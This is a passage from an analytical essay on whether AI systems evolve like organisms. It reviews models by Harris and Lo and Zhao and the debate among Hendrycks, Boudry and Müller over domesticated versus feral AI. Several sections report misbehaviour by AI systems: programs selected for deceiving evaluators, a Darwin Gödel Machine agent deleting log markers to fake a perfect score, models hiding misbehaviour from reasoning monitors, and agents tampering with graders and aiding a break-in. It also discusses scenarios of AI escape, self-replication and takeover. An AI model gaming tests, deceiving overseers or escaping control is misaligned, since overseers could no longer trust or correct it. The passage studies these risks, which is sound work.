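A piece of code can also spread even if it harms the programs that contain it. Suppose that programs with the code leave 5% fewer copies than those without it, but that in each generation the code gets into one unrelated program for every ten that already have it. While the code is rare, it becomes 4.5% more common each generation ($1.10 \times 0.95 = 1.045$). Plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria pass to one another, can spread in the same way.

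### Redesign in a single step

Most inherited changes in nature are small, although an organism sometimes inherits an extra copy of a chromosome, and a small mutation can occasionally produce an extra limb. Boudry and Friederich expect AI development to include complete replacements, designed from scratch by people or AI systems. Replacing a system can remove the resemblance between parent and offspring that selection needs. If a new version keeps nothing of its predecessor's approach to a task, the success of that approach has no effect on later versions.

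### Less Darwinian, or faster?

Boudry and Friederich argue that foresight, borrowing and large leaps each make evolution less typically Darwinian. When borrowing tangles lines of descent, they write, natural selection "loses traction". The same reasoning applies to inherited learning, because a population can improve through learning even if all its members leave the same number of copies.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels emphasise speed instead. They use the term "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve, according to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. Such systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations, according to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Steels called the potential speed "deeply alarming". Lo and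 Zhao cite a 1991 essay in which Farmer and Belin already predicted that artificial organisms could take control of their own evolution and would then evolve far faster than living things, for the same two reasons.

Evolution can be both less Darwinian and faster, so these claims are compatible. The disagreement is about danger. Boudry and Friederich think selection produces selfish creatures when it is blind, and they see no reason to expect a self-improving AI to direct its own evolution more blindly than human breeders would. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry agrees with Müller and his colleagues that the AI debate needs more evolutionary thinking but considers the dangerous scenario further off than they do. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty doesn't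 justify postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm. That is a reason to act early, but it doesn't show whose forecast is right. Mathematical models can help by separating the effects of design from those of selection.

### Harris's tree of programs

Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, applies the mathematics of mutation and selection to programs that design their successors. The number of possible programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits. Almost all of them would crash or do nothing useful, but Harris expects many could design successors. Random DNA mutations are roughly reversible, but these programs would become more complex over the generations, so a line of descent would practically never return to an earlier program. He therefore represents the possibilities as a tree that starts from one program and branches for ever.

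Two quantities determine what happens in the tree. $Q_{nm}$ is the probability that program $m$, when it proposes a successor, proposes program $n$. It depends only on the program and the computer that runs it. The fitness $f_m$ is the amount of computing power that people allocate to the descendants of program $m$. People can refuse to run a proposed program, but they can't choose what a given program will propose. If $y_m(t)$ is the amount of program $m$ in generation $t$, the next generation contains

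$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm}\, f_m\, y_m(t)$$

of program $n$.

Fitness can keep falling in this model. In the single line of programs mentioned earlier, where each program designs one successor, fitness could halve at every step indefinitely. The people in charge can reduce funding, but they have no rival program to fund instead. With only one program in each generation, the selection term in the Price equation is always zero, and the transmission term is minus half of the current fitness.

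Harris admits that it seems odd for a program to keep designing worse successors. However, a temporary decline could be a necessary step towards later success, so a program's own fitness is a poor guide to how its descendants will do. He measures their long-run success by the lineage exponent. If one unit of program $n$ has $Z_n(s)$ units of descendants after $s$ generations, its lineage exponent is

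$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

when this limit exists. It is the factor by which the lineage grows per generation in the long run. More precisely, it is the geometric mean over generations of the lineage's average fitness, much like the growth rate in probability matching.

For example, suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. Starting from equal amounts, A's descendants outnumber B's by 3 to 1 after one generation. B's lead by 4 to 3 after three generations and by 512 to 3 after ten. B's lineage takes over, even though A itself had the higher fitness, because the exponents (the long-run growth factors per generation) are 1 for A and 2 for B.

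A program's descendants can have a lower exponent than the program itself but not a higher one, because its exponent already reflects the best that any of its descendants can do. Harris illustrates this with a tree in which the first program has a fitness of 1 and every program is equally likely to design a better or a worse successor. The change in fitness is 1/2 in the first generation and halves with each generation after that. A line that starts with a step down to 0.5 can never get above 1, whereas a line that always steps up approaches 2. Each downward step permanently lowers the limit on that line's fitness, and eventually the descendants of any program off the all-upward path make up a negligible share of the population.

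### Keeping an unchanged copy

One remedy for declining fitness is to keep the old version. Harris models this with a condition he calls η-locking, which requires every program to have a probability of at least $\eta$ of proposing a locked copy of itself. The locked copy has the same fitness and produces only more locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to $f^*$, the highest level that programs in the tree can reach or approach.

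The proof compares two growth rates. Choose a level $a$ slightly below $f^*$ but above $(1-\eta)f^*$. Some program in the tree has a fitness $b$ greater than $a$, and its locked copies multiply by $b$ in every generation. Now consider everything except the locked copies with fitness above $a$:

- Programs with a fitness of $a$ or less multiply by at most $a$.
- Unlocked programs with a fitness above $a$ turn at least a share $\eta$ of their successors into locked copies with fitness above $a$. The rest of their successors therefore multiply by at most $(1-\eta)f^*$, which is less than $a$.

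The locked copies with fitness above $a$ therefore grow relative to everything else by a factor of at least $b/a$ per generation, so their share of the population approaches 100%. Since $a$ can be arbitrarily close to $f^*$, average fitness must approach $f^*$.

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $f^* = 2$, for example, $a$ could be 1.9 and $b$ could be 1.95. The locked copies would then gain about 2.6% per generation, or a thousandfold in 266 generations, counting from when a program with a fitness of 1.95 first appears. The theorem puts no limit on how long that takes. Also, $f^*$ is the fitness of the best program that this starting program and its successors would ever propose, not that of the best possible program.

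Perfect copying makes selection reliable here because good designs survive while other programs experiment, although there would be no evolution if every program only copied itself perfectly. Under the weaker condition that every program has a chance $\eta$ of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness can fluctuate forever, and its long-run geometric mean is guaranteed only to be at least $\eta f^*$.

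The upper limit on fitness also matters. Without one, a new program can be so fit that its descendants vastly outnumber all earlier locked copies, while most of its successors have zero fitness. Programs with zero fitness could then repeatedly make up nearly 90% of the population, even with locking at $\eta = 0.1$.

### Selection for deception

A program has high fitness if people keep funding it, whether or not it is good for them. Harris shows that if a program's average value to people is bounded and depends smoothly on its fitness, that value converges to its level at $f^*$. But if one bad program could cause unlimited harm, the expected outcome can be catastrophic even though almost every program has close to the maximum fitness.

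He also considers programs that gain funding by misleading the people who evaluate them. Fitness is then the sum of a contribution from real capability and a contribution from deception:

$$f = f_C + f_D$$

He assumes that programs inherit capability and deception independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. With locking and a limit on fitness, the contributions of both traits converge to their maximum. Suppose capability can contribute at most 6 and deception at most 4. Average fitness then approaches 10, which requires both contributions to approach their limits. When the average is 9.9, deception must contribute at least 3.9.

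The result depends on these assumptions. If deceiving evaluators used computing power that a program needed for its work, the two contributions couldn't both be at their maximum, and selection would produce a compromise between them. If evaluators detected and defunded deceptive programs often enough, $f_D$ would be negative and selection would remove deception.

Harris suggests using objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement to decide which programs to fund. He expects programs to exploit these criteria too, but thinks the change could remove selection for deceiving human evaluators. That seems right, but the protection may be limited, because selection in Ofria's automatic test still produced programs that behaved differently when tested, even though no human judged them.

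Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Its programs do not communicate, form coalitions or adjust their designs to what other programs and people do. The model covers foresight and large redesigns, but its tree excludes merging two programs or reusing parts of earlier ones. Such borrowing between lineages is already routine in software. It could rescue lines that have taken a wrong step, and it could also spread a successful method of deception much faster than inheritance would.

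### How fast three mechanisms adapt

Harris's theorem gives no timetable. Lo and Zhao compare speeds directly. They use Brennan and Lo's model, in which individuals choose between two actions and the best split matches how often each action succeeds. In their main example, action $a$ succeeds 40% of the time until the environment changes, and 60% of the time afterward. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already chooses $a$ 60% of the time, and everyone else starts by choosing it 40% of the time.

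The population can adapt in three ways:

- Under Darwinian evolution, behaviours stay fixed and only the shares of the two lineages change.
- Under Lamarckian evolution, the badly adapted lineage also learns, closing a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour in each generation, and passes on the result.
- Under agent-directed evolution, the badly adapted lineage also generates $n$ variants of its behaviour before learning. Each closes a random fraction of the gap, up to a limit $\rho$, and an evaluator picks the best.

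Lo and Zhao measure how quickly each mechanism reduces the growth that a population loses through bad behaviour. This loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between the population's average behaviour and the best behaviour. Learning closes a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap in each generation, so the loss is multiplied by $(1-\lambda)^2$, a rate of decline of $-2\ln(1-\lambda)$. Selection alone reduces the loss at a rate of $2\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the growth advantage of the better lineage, here 0.081 per generation. Searching among variants adds $2G$ to the rate from learning, where $G$ depends on $n$ and $\rho$.

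The table gives their results for $\lambda = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.5$ and a single variant per generation.

| Mechanism | Long-run rate | Generations to remove 99% of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 0.16 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 0.21 | 22 |
| Agent-directed | 0.82 | 6 |

The Darwinian population adapts slowly mainly because the better lineage starts so rare. That lineage takes about $\ln(10{,}000)/0.081 \approx 114$ generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half of the population. A population that learns doesn't have to wait for this growth. If no individual had the new behaviour at the start, the Darwinian population would never adapt, because the model has no mutation.

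Learning beats selection in the long run only if

$$\lambda > 1 - e^{-\Delta}$$

which is 7.8% in this example. With $\lambda$ at 1%, the Lamarckian population needs 223 generations to remove 99% of the loss, more than the Darwinian one. Agent-directed evolution is always faster than Lamarckian evolution in the model, but that follows from how Lo and Zhao set it up. Every variant moves in the right direction, and the evaluator always recognises the best one. The ranking shows how much search can help when evaluation works, and real search may be much less reliable.

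Additional variants help less and less. In the example, five variants per generation reduce the time from 6.2 generations to 4.1, and twenty reduce it only to about 3.7. If each variant uses 5% of the resources that a generation of learning does, total resource use is lowest with nine variants when one variant can close the whole gap, five when it can close at most half, and three when it can close at most a fifth. An agent that minimises its resource use therefore searches less when the problem is harder.

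### Search with a wrong evaluator

If the evaluator has the wrong target, the agents approach that target just as quickly as they would have approached the right one, and generating more variants speeds them up further. Their measured performance keeps improving, while their true loss settles above zero.

Natural selection can eventually correct the population, because the lineage with the right behaviour still grows faster, but it corrects small errors very slowly. If the evaluator's target is 55% instead of 60%, the agents lose only about 0.5% of growth per generation. By the same calculation as before, a correct lineage that starts at one in 10,000 needs about 1,800 generations to make up half the population, while the agents get close to the wrong target in about six. Correction also requires that a lineage with the right behaviour still exists, and there might be none if every developer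 used the same faulty test.

Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system in which AI agents modify their own code and keep the changes that score well. The system's check for agents that falsely claimed to have used a tool relied on certain markers in their logs. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers without fixing the underlying problem.

### How far AI systems design their successors

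Systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine mostly redesign the software around a language model, such as its prompts and tools, rather than the model itself. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) counts this as recursive self-design if an AI-driven process proposes the changes and later rounds can build on the versions kept. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes two other ways AI can improve AI, through data and through groups of specialised agents that divide the work.

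Lo and Zhao mention AIDE², a similar system from 2026 that repeatedly modifies its own code and evaluates the results. They also describe a much larger search of the same general kind. OpenAI said in September 2026 that roughly 10,000 AI agents, sharing findings as they worked, had taken about 88 hours to reach a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The agents were looking for a proof rather than designing successors.

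Harris writes that AI systems already play a substantial and growing role in designing the next generation, though people still control the computing power. Boudry and Friederich point out that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by competing with other models and making slightly different copies of itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² rewrite parts of themselves, while each program in Harris's model designs a complete successor.

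### Which biological predictions survive

Even when a designer creates every variant, traits that lead to more copies still spread if later versions inherit them. This includes traits that exploit a test. Such traits arose through random mutation in Avida and through deliberate changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Selection still doesn't guarantee that fitness will rise, because a line of designers can get worse just as a mutating population can.

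Biological evolution's predictions about pace and gradual change no longer hold when variants are designed. A designer who can foresee the result can make a change that would be harmful if only half finished, and inherited learning can change a whole population before any lineage has had time to take over. A complete redesign can also discard a variant before selection has had much effect. In ten generations, a 2% advantage raises a variant's share only from 1% to about 1.2%. Small advantages therefore matter mostly in parts that redesigns leave in place, such as a code library or training data that every new version uses, because selection can act on those parts for longer.

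Objectives become harder to predict when variants are designed. Humans still have desires that no longer lead to children, because evolution removes them slowly if at all. A designer who noticed an outdated objective could remove it from the next version, but a designer could also introduce a harmful one in a single step, by mistake or on purpose. Boudry and Friederich argue that Darwinian evolution would produce deceptive, selfish AI only if selfishness increased over many generations without developers acting against it, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this. That argument is less reassuring for designed variants, because a harmful objective doesn't have to build up gradually. Whether it then spreads depends on who decides which versions to copy.

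## Does it matter who controls reproduction?

People still decide which AI systems to build, sell and copy, so one might expect AI to evolve towards whatever people like. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks expects something worse. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will push companies and governments into adopting systems that act against human interests. His argument has three premises:

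1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition makes selection strong enough to override what designers intend.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish traits.

He uses "selfish" for behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, regardless of intent. An AI that takes over a person's job is often selfish in this sense, even if nobody meant any harm.

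### From competition to selfishness

AI development plausibly meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Systems vary because armies and companies want different ones. Developers base new versions on old ones, and even a system trained from scratch reuses earlier designs and data. Customers adopt some systems more than others. Boudry and Friederich agree that this meets the minimum conditions.

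Hendrycks imagines two companies to explain how competition could override designers' intentions. One tells its AI agent never to break the law, while the other tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and can also profit from undetected crimes, so it tends to win. Companies that check every decision likewise lose to companies that don't. Hendrycks adds that developers have already given up some safety for performance. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules people could read, whereas today's systems learn for themselves in ways their developers only partly understand.

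This history supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. Developers gave up transparency because customers cared more about performance, but customers would be quicker to object to an AI that disobeyed them. The example of the two companies also depends on how often rule-breakers get caught. Suppose that rule-breaking agents leave 5% more copies than law-abiding ones, but that in each generation owners catch and withdraw a share $d$ of them. They spread only if

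$$1.05\,(1-d) > 1$$

so catching 5% of them per generation is enough to stop them. The argument is therefore much stronger for offences that people rarely detect.

Hendrycks uses examples from nature to argue that selection produces selfishness. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. Animals also cooperate, but he doubts that the mechanisms behind their cooperation would protect people. Reciprocity lasts only while people have something to offer in return, and kin selection would favour AI systems that help similar systems rather than people. An AI system also needs no bad motive to spread in ways that harm people. One that is built into a company's daily operations will probably last longer than one the company can easily remove.

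### Selection by breeders

Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions can hold even if a breeder chooses the parents, but Hendrycks's examples of selfishness come from populations without a breeder. Many dog breeds are docile because people killed aggressive animals or refused to breed from them. People who wanted fighting dogs selected for aggression and got aggressive dogs.

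Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this criterion, since most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider current AI fully domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop and release. They don't claim that this control makes AI safe. An army, for example, could breed AI weapons for killing while controlling every copy.

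They also concede much of Hendrycks's case. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing power, they would be feral, and selection could make them as selfish as he fears.

One objection to Boudry and Friederich's view is that an AI might understand how people select it and hide its selfishness. They answer that a system must already be selfish to do this, so hiding cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good answer for deliberate pretence, but programs in Avida and in the Z80 experiment had no motives, yet evolved to behave differently when tested, so selection can produce the same effect without prior selfishness.

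### What happened to domesticated animals

Breeders often get traits they did not select for. Nearly all Dalmatians have two copies of a mutation that raises the uric acid in their urine and can cause bladder stones. Breeders probably spread it by accident while selecting for clear spots. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have gone feral, notes that domestication can also make organisms less able to live in the wild. In an extreme case, bulldogs have such large heads that vets deliver most litters by Caesarean section, so the breed could hardly survive without people.

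Something similar to the Dalmatian's mutation has happened in AI. Users tend to prefer chatbots that agree with them, so developers who train on those preferences get systems that flatter people, although few of them wanted this.

Dogs also complicate the argument about domestication. By common estimates, about three quarters of the world's dogs live in villages or on streets and choose their own mates. Most still tolerate people, which makes sense because they live largely on human waste and handouts. Dingoes descend from dogs that people brought to Australia at least 3,000 years ago, but they hunt for themselves and mostly avoid humans. Docility seems to last without breeders where it still helps animals feed and reproduce.

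Feral populations don't simply return to their wild form. In 2016 Martin Johnsson and colleagues studied feral chickens on the Hawaiian island of Kauai and found signs of selection mostly in different parts of the genome from those that domestication had changed. An AI that escaped control might therefore keep some of its trained behaviour for a long time, but nobody could assume it would keep the parts that make it safe.

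Honeybees provide a more worrying precedent than dogs. In 1956 the geneticist Warwick Kerr brought African honeybees to Brazil to breed bees that would produce more honey in a tropical climate. The following year, 26 swarms escaped. Their descendants interbred with European honeybees and spread as far as Texas by 1990. These hybrids attack in much larger numbers than European bees do. Kerr had not wanted this aggression, but he could not select against it once the bees were reproducing without him. Brazilian beekeepers eventually learned to work with the new bees, so the escape was harmful but not a catastrophe for beekeeping.

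### Selection by markets

No single breeder directs a market, so selection by customers may produce an outcome that no buyer or seller intended. Boudry and Friederich nevertheless deny that ruthless competition must produce ruthless products, and they compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy. Aviation's safety record supports their view. Airlines compete hard, yet a passenger's risk of dying fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra.

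Aviation had advantages that AI may lack. Everyone can see a crash, the customers are among its victims, and regulators can ground an aircraft. Competition has done much less to limit aviation's carbon emissions, which have grown with air travel and mostly harm people other than the passengers. Markets are therefore likely to favour AI systems that obey their users and avoid failures that users notice. They will do little by themselves to remove traits that harm other people, or that harm users without their knowledge.

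### The exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published their paper on evolvable AI in PNAS in April 2026. According to The Living Library, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. This is nearly the same as the distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

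Three researchers disagree with Boudry and Friederich about how long a breeder can stay in control. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them harder to manage, but developers breed AI for intelligence, which could help it deceive people and escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for escape, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. An AI doesn't have to be very intelligent to do harm, since even the rabies virus manipulates the animals it infects. The researchers therefore want complete, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems.

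Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that greater ability does not by itself create a wish to dominate, since programmers have improved chess computers for decades without making them harder to control. Border collies, which breeders selected for both skill and obedience, partly support him. But neither example tests the main worry, because a chess computer cannot affect who copies it and a collie cannot understand a breeding programme. An AI agent that can write software and persuade people might be able to do both.

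Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that nobody controls all AI breeding. Anyone can modify a model once its developers have published it. Even if the developers selected for docility, social media platforms may favour versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may favour versions that attack computers. Boudry replies that the platforms and criminals are still breeders with their own purposes, like tobacco companies that made cigarettes addictive. He thinks a variety of breeders makes AI less likely to evolve towards one selfish type.

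Boudry is probably right about the typical system, but having many developers also increases the chance that one of them makes a serious mistake. If each of 1,000 developers independently had a 0.1% chance per year of releasing an AI that reproduced without supervision, the annual chance of at least one release would be $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. Boudry thinks such a release is likely to happen eventually, by accident or on purpose.

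Boudry does not expect feral AI to end the world. He thinks defenders would fight it much as they have fought computer viruses, with neither side winning permanently, and he notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The history of computer viruses is weak evidence for this, because people wrote nearly all the new versions. The comparison with parasites also applies only to AI that needs people, since a parasite dies if it destroys its only host, while AI that can live without people would survive their extinction. Boudry acknowledges that humans drove several large animal species to extinction, but points out that feral AI would face well-behaved AI as well as people.

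Boudry also wrote to PNAS that the danger is further off than the paper suggests. Müller and colleagues replied in July that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers mostly judge complex AI systems by testing their behaviour, which can miss rare failures. A simple calculation supports this. If a system passes 10,000 tests in a row, testers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. That still allows about 300 failures a day in a system used a million times daily.

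| Question | Hendrycks | Boudry | Müller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI already evolving beyond human control? | Competition is moving it that way | No, people select it | Not yet, but it may be soon |
| Can human selection keep AI docile? | Not reliably under competition | Yes, where breeders want docility | Less reliably as AI gets more intelligent |
| Would feral AI be dangerous? | Yes, possibly catastrophic | Yes, but probably not an existential threat | Yes, possibly catastrophic |
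| What should people do? | Combine several imperfect safeguards | Probably ban self-replicating agents | Keep complete control of AI reproduction |

Both sides of the PNAS exchange want to stop AI from reproducing without supervision, so their practical disagreement is narrower than it seems. They disagree about how soon unsupervised reproduction could happen and whether selection by people will keep AI docile until then. Neither side has measured how controllability changes as AI systems become more capable, and that evidence would help most.

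*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes checking each system for the ingredients of evolution. An assessor would check whether the system can create new instances of itself, whether its memories, tools or code persist, and whether it can modify them. Other checks would cover pressures that favour some variants over others, and access to the internet, cloud computers or robots. Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep records of each system's ancestry and prevent it from deploying itself or acquiring cloud computing without permission. These measures would make the distinction between breeders and ecosystems much easier to apply. But the proposed thresholds are mostly prohibitions, and the letter gives no number at which a system becomes too evolvable.

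### Copying oneself and evolving

A natural candidate for that number is $R$, the average number of surviving copies that each copy makes before someone deletes it. Epidemiologists use the same symbol for infections. If a copy tries to spread 20 times and succeeds 4% of the time, $R$ is 0.8, and the line will die out after producing an average of five copies, including the first. With a success rate of 6%, $R$ is 1.2, and a line that survives its first few generations reaches a million copies after roughly 76 generations.

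Müller and colleagues cite evaluations in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by exploiting weaknesses in other machines, and add that this ability did not come from evolution. Such evaluations measure whether a system can make a working copy in a laboratory. On the open internet, copies would also have to find and keep enough computing power while people tried to remove them, so laboratory success does not show whether $R$ would exceed 1.

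Even a growing population of copies would not evolve without inherited differences. An AI agent could create these by rewriting its instructions or notes. Evolution could also begin while $R$ is still below 1, as biologists think happens in some new epidemics. If a system had $R = 0.8$ and one copy in 1,000 had a change that raised $R$ above 1, about one release in 250 would produce such a variant before dying out. Many small escapes could therefore be dangerous even if each one ended by itself.

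*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers cannot evolve into humans' successors unless they learn to copy themselves without any human help and keep getting better at it. This requirement is reasonable for evolution outside human control, but too strict for the future Hendrycks describes, in which companies do the copying because they cannot afford to stop.

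### A formal model of helpful AI

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, published on Marginal Revolution in April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had offered only a verbal argument when evolutionary biology and economics are full of models. He suggested a model should include the fact that people will copy and recommend AI systems that please them, at least at first, and that they can offer AI systems contracts that reward good results. According to economic theory, such contracts can work as well as direct supervision if the agent does not mind risk. But they work only if the AI values the reward, a condition Cowen did not discuss.

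Lo and Zhao have since built a model in which human choices affect AI reproduction (*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, 2026), as a companion to their comparison of Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution. Each AI system either helps people, which uses a fraction $c$ of the resources it could have spent on copying, or spends everything on copying. In each AI generation (one cycle of training and use), a fault in shared software or hardware disables a whole lineage with probability $p$. After such a fault, only the systems that someone restores leave copies.

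In the simplest case, people restore exactly the helpful systems and a lineage cannot restore itself. Let $f$ be the share of a lineage's systems that help, $m$ the number of copies that an unhelpful system makes in a normal generation, and $h$ the number that a restored system makes after a fault. The lineage's long-run growth rate is

$$p\ln(fh) + (1-p)\ln\big(m(1-cf)\big)$$

The slope of this expression is zero when $p/f = (1-p)c/(1-cf)$, which simplifies to

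$$f = \frac{p}{c}$$

or 1 if $p/c$ is larger than 1. Helping works like insurance. A lineage that never helps grows fastest in normal generations but disappears at the first fault. If faults occur in 2% of generations and helping costs 10% of resources, selection favours a lineage in which one system in five helps.

This result is fragile. With the same figures, selection favours any helping only if people correctly tell helpful systems from unhelpful ones more than about 86% of the time. Even perfect recognition is not enough if a lineage can restore its own systems about a fifth as well as people can. The result also assumes that systems in a lineage choose independently. If all copies of a model acted alike, a lineage could not insure itself by having only some of them help.

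Rewards in normal generations are more effective than restoration after faults. Suppose that people recognise helpful and unhelpful systems with accuracy $s$ and reward those they judge helpful with extra copies worth a fraction $B$ of normal output. Selection favours helping by every system if

$$(2s-1)\,B \ge c$$

This resembles Hamilton's rule, with $2s-1$ in place of relatedness. With 90% accuracy and a cost of 10%, a reward of 12.5% is enough. So Cowen was right that people's preferences could change the outcome, as long as people can tell which systems really help them. Rewarding AI systems in general does not work, because if helpful AI makes people richer and they spend the money on all AI systems equally, unhelpful lineages gain just as much without the cost of helping.

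Punishment is harder to get right. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI: those that ignore people's wishes, those that comply, those that pretend to comply, and those that copy themselves outside human control. Before any punishment, complying reduces the number of copies by 10%, pretending by 15% and escaping by 20%. Evaluators misjudge 10% of the systems that ignore people's wishes or comply with them. The table shows how many copies each type makes, relative to an unpunished system with none of these reductions.

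| Reduction in copying for systems judged unhelpful | Ignores | Complies | Pretends | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.91** | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | **0.87** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | **0.85** | 0.80 |

Ignoring people works best when the penalty is weak. If the penalty is severe, mistaken judgements hurt compliant systems so much that pretending to comply works better. Compliance wins for penalties between about 12% and 56%, so imperfect control doesn't always select for escape, contrary to the warning from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. In the model, more accurate evaluation would allow stronger penalties without favouring pretence, as long as pretending is a greater burden than complying.

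Pretending to comply is a realistic possibility. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping. Lo and Zhao also cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Boudry attributes much apparent deception to language models continuing a story in which deception makes sense. That explanation fits invented scenarios better than it fits a real break-in, but the break-in is not evidence that deception has evolved over generations either.

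Lo and Zhao also ask whether people would keep making the effort to evaluate AI. In their model, if only evaluators make that effort but everybody benefits, people who do not evaluate have more children, and evaluation disappears. This seems the least convincing part of their argument, because human selection takes many generations and a government can pay evaluators out of taxes. But voters or companies could also stop funding evaluation to save money, and that could happen within a year.

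People may die out even if some AI activity is helpful. In the model, helpful AI activity increases human population growth and unhelpful activity reduces it, and both effects strengthen as AI becomes more common. If AI can outgrow humanity without human help and too little of its activity is helpful, the human population falls to zero. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, the outcome depended on when random faults occurred, and people came out ahead within ten human generations in 52% of runs. AI that needs people to recover from faults never drives them to extinction in the model, because its numbers fall as theirs do. Nobody has measured the quantities behind these results, so they show which factors matter but are not a forecast.

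Good behaviour that people establish through control can disappear after control ends. If helpful systems leave 5% fewer copies per generation than unhelpful ones, AI goes through 50 generations in one human generation, and people no longer favour helpful systems, the ratio of helpful to unhelpful systems falls to about $0.95^{50}$, or 8% of its starting value, within one human generation. The decline can be much slower if people still preferentially restore helpful systems. In three simulated cases, at least 87% of AI activity was still helpful on average over the first human generation after control ended. The long-run shares were only 20% to 48%, but a typical population took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to them.

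## Would long-run competition remove objectives that do not serve reproduction?

Helpful AI declines in Lo and Zhao's model. More generally, if competition lasts long enough, it might remove every objective that does not favour reproduction. Helping people, making art and raising happy children all use resources that a competitor could spend on copying itself.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described two futures of this kind in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one, people have uploaded their minds to computers and find it cheaper to hire specialised programs for mental tasks than to do them themselves. Those who hand over more of their thinking do better, until the economy consists of programs working for one another and nobody is conscious. In the other, minds remain conscious but never stop working, because those that spend time on humour, love or games fall behind. Bostrom argued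 that although evolution has produced beings who enjoy such things, there is no guarantee that it will continue to do so. He did not claim that either future was likely.

Some of these activities might last because they are wasteful. A peacock's heavy tail shows peahens that he is healthy enough to carry it, and human art and humour may have a similar origin. Bostrom doubted that this would protect these activities, since future minds might have less wasteful ways to prove their quality, such as letting an auditor inspect them.

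### Hanson's race to the frontier

The economist Robin Hanson had already applied a mathematical version of the argument to space colonisation in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In his model, colonists send out "seeds" that land at "oases" such as stars, grow there and launch more seeds. He assumes that colonists' values vary, that each colony acts on its own, and that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever arrives first takes them. He also assumes that the wave of colonists has spread for long enough that selection determines who is at the front.

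Suppose a colony waits for a time $s$ and gathers resources $R(s)$. A seed costs $C$, and on average a colony must launch $A$ seeds for one to survive a journey of length $x$. The number of seeds that arrive is then

$$G = \frac{R(s)}{C\,A}$$

A lineage can advance faster by launching sooner, which reduces $R$, or by flying farther before it lands, which raises $A$. Either change lowers $G$. As long as $G$ is above 1, some lineage can make such a change, pull ahead and still replace itself, so the front speeds up until $G$ equals 1. At that point, if each colony at the front turns its resources into a million seeds, only one succeeds.

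Colonists at the front would also put far more resources into each seed to make it tougher. If dust destroys a constant share of seeds per light-year and only one in a trillion survives, halving the loss rate would let one in a million survive. A colony would do better with the tougher seeds even if each took several hundred thousand times as many resources to make.

Most of the colonised volume eventually lies far behind the front. Hanson expects colonists there to keep their ancestors' preferences, so they would hurry after the front instead of building lasting civilisations. He compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks, because the colonists would leave resources that take a long time to extract, perhaps including most of a star's mass.

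That leaves more room for other objectives than the paper's title suggests. A slower wave of colonists with different preferences could follow and use what the first wave ignored. Hanson estimates that a second wave at 79% of the first wave's speed would reach about half the volume ($0.79^3 \approx 0.49$). He lists slower waves and coordination between colonies among the things he neglected. His model is good evidence about who would reach empty stars first under his assumptions, but much weaker evidence about who would live there a million years later.

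### Expansion as a means

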